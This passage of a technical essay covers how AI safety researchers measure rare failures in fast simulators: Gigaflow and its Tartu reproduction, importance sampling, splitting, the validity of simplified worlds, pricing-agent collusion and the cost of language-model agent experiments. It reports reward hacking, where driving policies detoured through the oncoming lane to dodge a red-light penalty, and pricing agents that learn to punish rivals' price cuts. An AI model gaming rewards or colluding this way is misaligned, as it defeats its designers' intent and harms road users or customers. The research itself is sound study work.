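A larger population also needs to be diverse if the effect depends on differences between agents. In the main *SocialJax* experiments with PPO, all agents in a world share one policy network, so they can't differ in how fast they learn. Guo and colleagues found that giving each agent its own network slowed training only slightly and led to nearly the same returns, so testing more diverse populations would be practical in these worlds.

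One large world counts as only one training run, however many agents it contains. Catching a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs takes 299 runs. At the speeds measured with 10,000 copies, simulating those runs for 10 million steps each would take 18 minutes for the small battle and 4.4 hours for the large one, not including the time for learning.

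## How rare failures can be found and counted

After training, a safety researcher may want to know how often a particular policy fails per episode, step or kilometre. This rate describes only that policy, so the researcher can use the whole budget for test episodes.

Suppose the researcher wants to show that the policy fails in fewer than one episode in a million. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about three million episodes without a failure. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the test takes 50 minutes at a million steps per second and 3.5 days at ten thousand. If one episode fails, the test needs 4.7 million episodes in total, and if two fail, it needs 6.3 million. The researcher should fix the number of episodes beforehand, because extending the test after every failure gives the policy extra chances to pass.

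Measuring a rate takes longer than putting a limit on it. With 100 observed failures, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. If one episode in a million fails, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million episodes, or 28 hours at the higher speed and almost four months at the lower. Road tests take far longer. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reports that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%.

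Episode length matters too. Many driving tests use nine-second scenes, and a car that failed in one of a million such scenes would fail about once every 104 days of continuous driving.

### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

Driving is a good test case because road users constantly affect one another and serious failures are rare. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated drivers with a simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each.

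All road users share one policy network, so the training is self-play, but they differ in size, handling and what they are rewarded for. One driver loses a lot of reward for a collision, and another loses almost none for running a red light. The network receives each driver's own reward weights but not those of its neighbours, so it must learn to cope with drivers whose aims it can't observe. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason.

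Training lasted a trillion steps, counting each road user's steps separately. The drivers covered 1.6 billion kilometres in just under ten days. At 10,000 steps per second, the same training would have taken more than three years. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and the drivers did not all merge reliably until they had trained for the full trillion steps.

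As the drivers improved, most of their experience became uneventful. Gigaflow therefore discarded the steps whose outcomes were close to the value network's predictions, about 80% of the total, and trained on the rest. This increased the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second.

To measure robustness, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each world and gave them all cautious settings. The cars made 15 decisions per second, compared with 3.3 in training, and each car's observations slightly overstated its own size. The researchers also switched off the random disturbances to the cars' movement and used ordinary traffic-light timings. On average, a car drove over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, before it hit another vehicle or left the road.

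This result requires a very fast simulator. A car makes about 8.3 billion decisions in 17.5 years of driving, the average time between incidents. Gigaflow's network can make 7.4 million decisions per second during training, so an incident would occur about every 19 minutes if the rest of the simulation kept up. At 10,000 decisions per second, incidents would occur almost ten days apart.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the average distance without the number of incidents behind it, so its precision is unclear. If there were ten, the true average could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.3 million kilometres. The test was also easier than the training, because it had no reckless drivers and every vehicle was at least 1.5 metres wide and at most 5.5 metres long, which excludes pedestrians, cyclists and lorries.

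### The attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen reported trying to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, because they hope eventually to put a self-driving car on the city's streets. They tested two kinds of network, Deep Sets, which resembles Gigaflow's, and a Transformer, which can relate every object in the scene to every other.

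The table compares the results. A CARLA driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and 100 is perfect. Waymax uses recorded street scenes in which a simple formula controls the other cars.

| Test | Gigaflow | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes (score) | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (score) | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes (score) | 92 | 18 | 23 |
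| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

These results don't refute Gigaflow's, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size and trained on 630 years of driving (Deep Sets) and 57 years (Transformer), compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Unlike the Tartu policies, Gigaflow's had also trained on versions of the CARLA maps. But the results show that another group can't yet expect similar reliability from the general method on a single GPU.

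On the CARLA routes, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and it lost most of its points for other reasons. The policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way, and got stuck in 17%. Some got stuck while overtaking, when they met an oncoming car and neither gave way.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in rules. The car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which CARLA still penalises if the car has not fully entered the intersection. The other 16% were examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The training simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only their own lane, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming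 lane.

The policies also ran many stop signs. Training didn't penalize this, partly because Tartu's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers reviewed, the car had no need to give way. In 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation. A raw count of violations would give all of these equal weight.

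### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask and colleagues then built scenarios on the Tartu map to find out which rules the Transformer had learned. When a car had to change lanes before turning, it turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases. But it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

The driving policy didn't learn which car has priority. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop line changed the outcome only once. The two cars never collided, but 63 encounters without a collision can only rule out a collision rate above about 5%.

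When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car usually avoided a collision by driving behind them (71%), but sometimes it stopped (14%) or drove across in front of them (15%).

These habits may be safe among copies of the same policy, which can resolve each encounter by reacting to each other's movements, but they're riskier around people. A human driver on a side road will expect the car on the main road to keep going, and a pedestrian may stop or step back when a car passes close behind. *SPACeR* (2025), which uses a model of human driving to guide self-play, calls such differences from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

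### How scenes and other drivers change the rate

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues wanted simulated drivers reliable enough to test other self-driving systems (*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, 2025). They trained a small network for a day on one GPU, using recorded street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving taxi company. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of agents reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

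Those averages include many agents that started next to their destination and only had to stay put. Without them, the collision rate was 0.5%. Since each scene lasts nine seconds, this is about one crash per half hour of driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as well below human ability. At least one agent failed in about 9% of the scenes, which is much higher than the rate per agent because each scene has many cars and any of them can fail. An engineer who used these drivers to test another system would therefore have many faulty tests to sort through.

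The policy did much worse in unfamiliar situations. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed the destinations behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of agents reaching them fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes brought it back to 100%, but this doesn't show how the policy would handle other unusual manoeuvres that the researchers didn't think to test.

A later study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), varied the other drivers. It compared one policy trained by self-play alone, others trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human driving, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision when the other cars were copies of the same policy and when they replayed recorded human driving.

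| Policy | Among its own copies | Among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| SMART, with 52 days of human data | 6.1% | 4.4% |

Both self-play policies would have shown a much lower collision rate if tested only among copies of themselves. The replayed drivers are imperfect substitutes for people, since they follow their recorded paths whatever happens and can run into a car from behind. Training with human data reduced the rate of collisions caused by the tested car from 2.1% to 0.7%. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate for policies trained with human data was three to four times as high, at 2.1 to 2.8%.

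The human data also made collisions less severe. Without it, 23.3% of collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely. With three hours or less of human data, only 2.0% did. Two policies with the same failure rate could therefore differ greatly in how much harm they cause.

Careless drivers also have a large effect. The Tartu simulator gave each driver a randomly chosen penalty for collisions. Pairs with at least one driver in the lowest tenth of the penalty range should make up 19% of pairs, but they accounted for 49% of collisions. Gigaflow's long test had no such drivers, which must have helped it reach 3 million kilometres.

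*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) changed the hazards instead of the drivers. Its simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to real street maps, so that these hazards appear often during training. On a standard benchmark of ordinary city driving, the resulting policy scored 94.2, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult situations, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier system.

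The policy was still less safe in those situations, scoring 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on a larger set of InterPlan scenes, compared with 99.0 in ordinary driving. Nobody has published an InterPlan score for Gigaflow, so the comparison doesn't establish that Gigaflow would do worse there, but Wu and colleagues point out that its training included no construction zones or jaywalkers.

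### What counts as a crash

Whether Gigaflow's result looks better or worse than human driving depends on which human crash rate it is compared with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite two rates. Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, while a study of ride-hail cars in San Francisco found one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The San Francisco study covered a crowded city and included unreported crashes. *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator that imitates natural traffic, adds a figure for Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system.

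| Driver | What counts | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|
| People, United States | Crash reported to the police | 829,000 km |
| People, San Francisco | Crash in data from ride-hail cars | 24,800 km |
| Gigaflow, long test | Any contact, or leaving the road | over 3 million km |
| Autoware in *TeraSim* | Crash in simulated traffic | 390 km |

Gigaflow's distance per incident was 3.6 times the first human figure and 121 times the second. The San Francisco definition of an incident is closer to Gigaflow's, but neither comparison supports the claim that Gigaflow drives more safely than people. Human drivers deal with bad weather, pedestrians and each other, while Gigaflow's cars faced only cautious copies of themselves.

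Researchers also have to decide which collisions a policy could have avoided. In Waymax, Gigaflow was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In 42% of the collisions, the vehicles already overlapped when the scene began, and in 56% the benchmark's cars caused the crash, for example by swerving into the tested car. Counting every collision gives a rate of one in 236 scenes, while counting only those five gives about one in 8,800. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the collisions so that others could check.

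Simulator errors matter more as the policy improves. Once Gigaflow's drivers rarely crashed, most of the remaining off-road incidents came from gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs they found. A researcher who reports a failure rate of one in a million should do the same, because a bug that appears once in 100,000 episodes would otherwise cause most of the failures counted.

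### Importance sampling

Plain sampling works well when failures are common. The *TeraSim* test needed only about 6,000 episodes, because Autoware crashed so often. For a very rare failure, even a fast simulator spends nearly all its time on uneventful episodes. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × (W₁F₁ + W₂F₂ + … + W_N F_N)

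Here N is the number of episodes, and Fᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight Wᵢ is p/q, where p is the probability of that episode's situation under normal conditions and q is its probability in the modified test.

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one episode out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. The failure rate is one in a million, so observing 100 failures would take about 100 million ordinary episodes. If the researcher makes a pedestrian run out in half of all episodes, about 100 failures occur in 20,000 episodes, which is 5,000 times fewer. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, again one in a million.

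The saving depends on knowing which situations cause failures. Suppose the car also fails once in a million ordinary episodes for an unrelated reason, which doubles the true rate. The modified test has only 10,000 episodes without a pedestrian, so it would almost certainly miss this failure, and its estimate would be half the true rate. If the failure did occur, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 101 in a million.

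The modified test must also give every possible failure some chance of occurring, because no weight can correct for an event that never appears. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ensures this by mixing a small share ε of broader sampling into the modified test. If that share consists of ordinary episodes, no weight can exceed 1/ε. The paper applies the method to a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary episodes.

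Groups of agents make the weights harder to control. If the researcher changes the probabilities of the agents' individual actions, the weight is the product of one ratio per changed action. Ten agents acting for 100 steps give 1,000 ratios. Even if each ratio is between 0.99 and 1.01, the product can range from 0.00004 to 21,000, and a few episodes with huge weights can determine the estimate. It's usually safer to change only one or two things, such as how often a pedestrian appears.

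Some failures come from a policy's own random choices under ordinary conditions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such failures occur by altering the model's internal parameters until the failure becomes common, then reweighting the results. The method limits the alteration to keep the estimate stable. The paper tests it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion attempts to observe 100 cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

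### Splitting a crash into stages

Researchers can also estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. Suppose two cars come within two metres of each other in 1% of episodes, 1% of those near misses narrow to half a metre, and 1% of those end in contact. The crash rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. *Splitting* measures each stage separately:

1. Run 10,000 episodes and save the state of the world whenever two cars come within two metres. This gives about 100 saved states.
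2. Restart the simulation 10,000 times from those states with new random numbers, and save the roughly 100 cases that reach half a metre.
3. Restart 10,000 times from the new states and count the crashes.

This takes 30,000 runs, many of them short, and produces about 100 crashes. An accelerator-native environment makes this easy because the program can copy a saved state and continue it with a different random key. Either the policy or the environment has to be random after the restart, because otherwise all copies of a state end in the same way.

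The 100 crashes contain less information than 100 independent ones, because many may descend from the same near miss. The method can also overlook an important cause. If most crashes involve a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, and such cyclists are rare among the near misses, the first 100 saved states may not include one. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the estimates would help reveal this.

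### Adversarial search

Researchers can search directly for examples of failure. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other cars, and earns reward when the tested system fails. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method and a related one to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. Both methods found failures where ordinary random testing had found none. The researchers then identified patterns common to the failures and used them to reproduce typical sensor faults in other scenes.

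Such a search doesn't measure how often failures happen, because it chooses situations for being dangerous. If it produces 500 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the 50% mostly reflects how good the search is. All 500 could be variations on a situation a truck meets every week, or on one it would meet once in a thousand years. To turn them into a rate, the researcher would need to know the probability of each situation in ordinary traffic, as in importance sampling, and account for the failures the search missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that these searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

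The two approaches work well together. A search can reveal that a truck fails when a sensor misjudges the speed of a merging car. Importance sampling can then estimate how often that error leads to a crash by simulating the error more often.

### Events missing from the simulator

All these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulated world. That rate is a sum over all the kinds of situation that the simulator produces:

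failure rate = sum of (how often each situation occurs × how often the policy fails in it)

A situation that the simulator can't produce adds nothing to the failure count, however dangerous it is. *SHRED* (2026) points out that pedestrians and cyclists in Gigaflow move by the same rules as cars, so a pedestrian can't turn around on the spot. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), self-play drivers until recently received a list of nearby objects and road features instead of camera images, so they couldn't mistake a child for a shadow and crash.

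Even after the missing situations are added, the simulated crash rate depends on how often each one occurs. *TerraZero* produces construction zones and jaywalkers often, which is useful for training, but its designers chose that frequency. Estimating the crash rate in a real city would require reweighting each hazard by how often it occurs there, and reliable data may not exist for the rarest ones.

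A hazard missing from the simulator can cause more crashes than all the hazards it includes. Suppose a car encounters a construction zone every 10,000 kilometres, and a policy like Gigaflow's, which never trained on them, crashes in one out of 100. That adds one crash per million kilometres, which would reduce the average distance between incidents from 3 million kilometres to 750,000. Driving another billion kilometres in the original simulator would not reveal these crashes because it has no construction zones.

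## What results from simplified environments can show

Gigaflow has no construction zones, and every fast simulator has similar gaps. Whether a gap matters depends on the claim, which can fail in three separate ways. The fast program may not match the original it replaced (*fidelity*), the behaviour may not match its label (*construct validity*), or the behaviour may occur in the simulation but not in the setting it is meant to describe (*external validity*). Fidelity doesn't guarantee validity, because a fast program can exactly reproduce a badly designed test.

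### Checking a copy against its original

The particle tasks in JaxMARL are copies of an older set, so both versions should give the same results. Rutherford and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of each task with random actions and found that every observation and reward agreed to within 0.0001 at every step. By the rule of three, a mismatch should affect fewer than 0.3% of randomly played episodes. However, trained agents don't act randomly; they hold positions and block each other for long stretches, and a random test could miss a bug that appears only then.

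Rutherford and colleagues tested their JAX version of the card game Hanabi on skilled play. They replayed 10,000 sequences of actions from agents trained in the original program and got the same states and scores. They also ran the trained agents in the JAX version, and the agents scored about as well as before.

A policy trained in the copy of the cooking game Overcooked was tested in both the copy and the original at regular intervals, and its scores were similar each time. This test would expose a trick that works only in the copy, but not an opportunity that exists only in the original, because agents trained in the copy never learn to use it. Suppose the original let one cook trap the other in a corner and the copy didn't. A researcher studying obstruction would find none in the copy, and the policies trained there could still score equally well in both.

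Karten and colleagues trained policies in both the original and new versions of the environment and scored each policy in the other version. They also used an *equivalence test*, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would accept, then have to show that the true difference is smaller. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference is weaker evidence, because with only a few runs it can miss a large difference. The paper reports that the simulated running robot passed the equivalence test with a margin of 100 points. But policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original. That 107-point gap exceeds the margin, so the reported pass is inconsistent with the reported averages.

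Trained policies can also score the same in two versions of a simulator even when training in each version produces policies of different strength. Policies trained in the original Pokémon simulator beat a scripted opponent in 31% of battles, while those trained in the new one won 41%, and each group's win rate was the same in both simulators. The battles therefore seem to follow the same rules, but something about the training differed. The difference may have been the amount of training, since the original is about 22,000 times slower, but Karten and colleagues don't explain the gap.

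A safety researcher who wants to know how often training goes wrong should therefore compare prevalence in the two versions as well. If the prevalence is 36% in both, showing that the two figures agree to within 10 points takes

(1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.1² ≈ 395 runs

in each version, for an 80% chance of success. Nearly all of the cost comes from the slow version, which would take 19 days on the particle task.

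### Environments that only resemble the original

SMAX is a new game modelled on the StarCraft battles. Rutherford and colleagues replaced the units with discs on a flat surface, left out three unit types with special abilities, and removed healing and shields. They also wrote a new computer opponent that searches for fleeing units. The opponent in the original benchmark marches to a fixed point, attacks whatever it meets on the way, and often lets fleeing units escape.

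SMAX also changed the scoring. In the original battle of 27 units against 30, a team acting at random earns about 10 of 20 possible points, because nearly all the points are for damage. In SMAX, damage always accounts for half the total and winning for the other half. Some battles, such as ten marines against eleven, became much harder, and others much easier. Scores from the two games are therefore not comparable. The same is true of MABrax, in which each agent controls some of a robot's joints. It runs on a slightly different physics engine from the original, and although learning looks similar, the scores differ.

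Simplification does not harm a study that compares two training methods within SMAX and makes claims only about SMAX. The risk is greater when a small design change affects the behaviour under study. Agents in Melting Pot, the model for the STORM grid-worlds, start with one "cooperate" and one "defect" coin, while agents in STORM start with none. An agent that collects three defect coins will always defect in STORM. If it had also started with Melting Pot's two coins, it would hold four defect coins and one cooperate coin, and by STORM's rule it would still cooperate 20% of the time. A study that counts agents who always defect could find more of them in STORM for this reason alone.

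Guo and colleagues also changed the layouts of the Melting Pot worlds they adapted. They sensibly used mixtures of cooperators and defectors to test whether each new world was still a social dilemma, rather than assuming it was.

### StarCraft agents that ignored the battle

The original StarCraft benchmark was designed to test whether agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the battlefield. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that in many of the original benchmark's battles, agents didn't need to see the battlefield at all. The researchers trained agents that received only the time step and their own number in the team. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with normal observations. They failed to learn a good policy on only four of the fourteen maps.

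They could do this because the same units started each battle in the same places against the same scripted opponent, so a team could learn a fixed sequence of moves and repeat it. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid all information about the units and used only the time step to predict how highly a trained QMIX team valued its position. For most of a battle, the predictions were off by only 5 to 10%. The win rates were accurate, but they didn't measure coordination with limited information.

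Such a mistake could seriously mislead a safety study. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams of agents by disturbing what some of the agents observed. A team that ignores its observations would be immune to this attack and look robust, but it would fail as soon as a battle started differently.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found a mild version of this in two particle tasks. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a team whose members each see only part of the world.) Adding noise to the observations reduced performance less in the task where the agents' actions depended less on what they observed.

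Ellis and colleagues fixed the benchmark by drawing the units and starting positions at random. Agents that knew only the time step then failed to learn a good policy on any map. To make hidden information matter as well, the researchers added a separate mode in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it. Teams did much worse in this mode than when every unit in range could see the enemy.

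The fast environments that researchers use now can still be mislabeled. Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from JaxMARL and related libraries, with ten seeds each. Memory should help when important information is out of sight, but it reliably did so in only 16 scenarios. These included all 12 SMAX maps, although *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had named SMAX among the benchmarks that demand too little reasoning from memory. Memory didn't reliably help in any Overcooked kitchen or in Hanabi. But Hanabi does hide information, since players can't see their own cards, so the more likely explanation is that the algorithms used their memory poorly.

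Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private information helps to predict a teammate's actions. It did in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens, where both cooks see everything, and in nine of the eleven kitchens in *OvercookedV2*, which hides information on purpose. In SMAX, it did in two thirds of the maps based on SMAC and the same share of those based on SMACv2. They suggest that SMACv2 may not have achieved its goal of making hidden information matter more. This seems too harsh, because they tested only three SMACv2 maps, and none included the mode that Ellis and colleagues added for that purpose.

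Their positive findings are also weaker than their negative ones, because chance alone will often produce a positive result. They counted an effect as present if its measured size exceeded the average for shuffled data in at least one agent under at least one training method.

The method Ellis and colleagues used on StarCraft also works for safety experiments. A researcher can hide the information agents would need for the behaviour attributed to them, train new agents without it, and check whether the result still occurs. Removing the pricing agents' memory of past prices was one such test.

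### Cameras, collisions and unfamiliar people

A result may not hold elsewhere even if the simulator is faithful and the label is correct. For example, agents in *CRAX*, the safe-learning benchmark, normally receive a list of numbers that includes distances to nearby hazards. In a separate experiment, they had to learn from small camera images, taken either from the robot itself or from outside, while the physics, the tasks and the limit on safety costs stayed the same.

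On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including ordinary PPO, which ignores safety. On the other three, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the list of numbers, and less still from the outside camera. The methods designed for safety gave up reward and still didn't reliably stay within the cost limit. An engineer who chose one of them for a camera-guided robot because it was safe with exact distances would be relying on a result that didn't carry over to cameras even in the same simulator. Longer training or larger networks might narrow the gap.

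Some dangers are missing from simulations because the physics engine can't represent them, or can do so only slowly. *CRAX* runs on MJX, which doesn't yet support certain kinds of collision between solid objects. The assistive-robot simulator by Hinckeldey and colleagues uses the same engine, which slows down sharply as the number of possible collisions grows, so they switched off collisions between parts that were unlikely to touch. This is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but safety tests need to include unlikely contact. If collisions between the robot's elbow and the person's leg were switched off, the elbow would pass straight through the leg and the test would record no injury. Users can restore the missing collisions by editing the model files, but this slows the simulation.

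The simulated person is also simplified. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people for each task, with different disabilities and different preferences about how hard, how fast and how often the robot should touch them. In the hardest test, a robot trained with the five who cared most about speed and was then tested with the other 625. Its performance dropped, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to the new preferences. The drop was much smaller when the robot had trained with more people, or with people chosen at random. A real patient would probably differ from all 630 simulated people more than those people differ from each other, so even the hardest test may be too easy.

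A round in a simulated market has no fixed length, so it is easy to overlook how long the same learning would take in a real one. If the Q-learning sellers of 2020 had set prices once an hour, they would have needed 97 years to learn, and any real market would have changed in that time.

### What simple worlds can establish

A market with two sellers and one demand formula is a poor model of a supermarket, but researchers know its competitive price exactly. In a realistic market with thousands of products, researchers must estimate that price, and an error in the estimate could look like collusion or hide real collusion.

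Researchers can also isolate causes in a simple world by changing one rule, leaving everything else as it is, and training a thousand pairs of agents under each version of the rule. They can't do this with real petrol stations, and the stations that adopt pricing software may differ from the rest in many other ways.

A simple simulated world can also prove that a failure is possible, because the proof needs only one case. If two sellers trained only on their profits learn to punish each other's price cuts, that refutes a company's claim that its pricing software can't collude because nobody programmed it to, however artificial the sellers' market. Realism matters only for the conditions that produced the failure. If the sellers could punish price cuts only because they saw each other's prices instantly, the finding applies to petrol stations that publish their prices but not to firms that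 negotiate in private.

Runs without collusion in a small simulated market can't rule out collusion in a real one. And if 36% of simulated pairs collude, that is no reason to expect 36% of real pairs to do so, because nobody chose the simulation's settings to match a real industry.

### What simple worlds leave out

In the standard pricing experiment, customers can't organise, a third seller can't enter the market, a manager can't overrule the software, and no competition authority is watching. The agents in the apple harvest can't leave for another orchard or agree on a quota, and the victim of an opponent-shaping agent can't refuse to play. People respond to harm in these ways, so an experiment without such responses may mainly show what happens to learners that can't get away from each other.

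Restoring one of these options can change the result considerably. When Banerjee let some buyers commit in advance to a seller that undercut its rival, the average markup fell by almost half. But extra options don't always reduce harm. If victims can leave, an exploitative agent can also move on to new victims who don't know its history. A seller that can complain to a regulator might use complaints to punish a rival for cutting prices. Researchers therefore can't assume that the simplified environment shows the worst case.

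The demand for speed may also influence which worlds researchers study. For example, fixed array sizes make it awkward to simulate new sellers entering a market, even though new sellers are one of the usual reasons high prices don't last. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that their own environments mostly re-create existing ones. Hinckeldey and colleagues defend their simple physics partly on the grounds that researchers in the field often use even simpler worlds. That defense is reasonable for a single benchmark, but if every benchmark relied on it, the field would gradually settle on whichever environments run fast.

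AI coding agents have weakened this objection by cutting the cost of translating a simulator to a few dollars. Karten and colleagues used them even for a card game that had no simulator suitable for training. They collected the rules from websites, built a Python version, and had an agent translate it for $4.98. The tests showed that an early attempt had applied the rules of a different card game.

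A competition authority is harder to simulate because it has no complete rulebook. Researchers have to decide what it notices, how long it takes to act and how firms respond, and they have no original program to test their code against. It is easy to program a regulator into a simulated market, but finding out how a real one behaves still takes research outside the simulator.

### Testing whether a result transfers

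If a result comes from a quirk of one simulator, it should not reappear when the experiment is repeated in another. *CRAX* ran this check on a four-legged robot that has to run without exceeding 2.62 metres per second. It trained the same type of algorithm on the same task in its own simulator and in the older Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds in each. In both, the reward settled near 3,000 and the safety cost near the limit of 25. But the robot in *CRAX* reached those levels after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less along the way.

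A claim about the robot's final safety would therefore have held in both simulators, but a claim about how much harm it does during training would not. The agreement on final safety is encouraging because the two programs handle contact differently and use different networks. However, both simulators derive from the same physics engine, MuJoCo, so they could share an error. The comparison also covers only one task, the easiest one to match.

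Researchers can also add realistic features one at a time to see which one makes a result disappear. In the pricing experiment, these might be a third seller, changing demand, limited stock and delayed information about the rival's price. With 100 runs per condition, the basic market and the four variants take 500 runs.

Features can interact, though. Ellis and colleagues found that random units and random starting positions together explained why the new StarCraft battles were hard. Delayed information might leave collusion intact when demand is steady but destroy it when demand changes, because a seller could no longer tell a rival's price cut from a drop in demand. Testing all 16 combinations of the four features takes 1,600 runs. Fast simulation helps a great deal with this, if the added features don't slow the simulator too much.

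Varying an experiment's settings shows how widely its result holds. *CRAX* did this for a task in which agents push a block to a goal, using three seeds per setting. With the standard settings, the FOCOPS method earned a reward of about 50, compared with 25 to 34 for three methods based on PPO. Lowering the PPO setting that limits how far the policy can change in an update raised all three to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. The safety costs of all four methods stayed close to the limit.

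Difficulty can matter just as much. The next table shows the number of *CRAX* tasks, out of eight, on which each of two methods kept its average cost below the limit. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, while PPOLag adjusts that rate during training.

| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | 7 | 8 | 8 |

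The two methods look equally safe at the easiest level, so a researcher who tested only that level would have had no reason to prefer PPOLag, which was by far the safer method on the harder tasks. Researchers need to measure a setting's real-world value only if the result fails to hold in part of that setting's plausible range. The number of parallel episodes is also worth varying, since changing it alone can remove collusion.

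The most demanding test of a simple model is to write down a prediction before running the experiment in a richer environment, because researchers who have seen the outcome can nearly always find a reason why the model agrees with it. Banerjee's remedy would be a good candidate, since the buyers' commitments lowered prices in the simple market by making undercutting profitable. A researcher could predict that the same commitments will reduce the markup by at least a quarter in a market with limited stock, and that a forced price cut will become profitable there too.

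The prediction could easily fail, because a seller with limited stock may run out before it has served all the buyers who committed to it. If the markup hardly falls, the remedy doesn't extend to markets with limited stock. If the markup falls but forced price cuts still lose money, the remedy works for a different reason than in the simple market, and the explanation from the simple market shouldn't guide the design of a remedy for a real market.

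## Why experiments on language-model agents remain expensive

A market with limited stock is more complex than the standard one, but its sellers are still small neural networks trained only on that market. Companies now deploy agents built on large language models, which can follow written instructions, negotiate and use software. Safety researchers want to know whether these agents collude too. A fast simulator helps much less with experiments on them, because simulating the environment is only a tiny part of the cost.

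Experiments on language-model agents usually use trained models without training them further. The researcher gives each agent a written role and goal, then lets the agents interact. For each action, the model processes a description of the agent's situation and generates a response. Developers charge for both the description and the response by the *token*, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

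### The cost of one simulated world

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. In one town, the two agents that ran on the model Claude took 8,168 actions between them, or about 4,000 each. Suppose a researcher runs a similar town in which all ten agents take 4,000 actions, and the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 300 for each action. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the developer's page on its strongest generally available model, gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. One run then costs

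10 × 4,000 × (10,000 × $8 + 300 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $3,680

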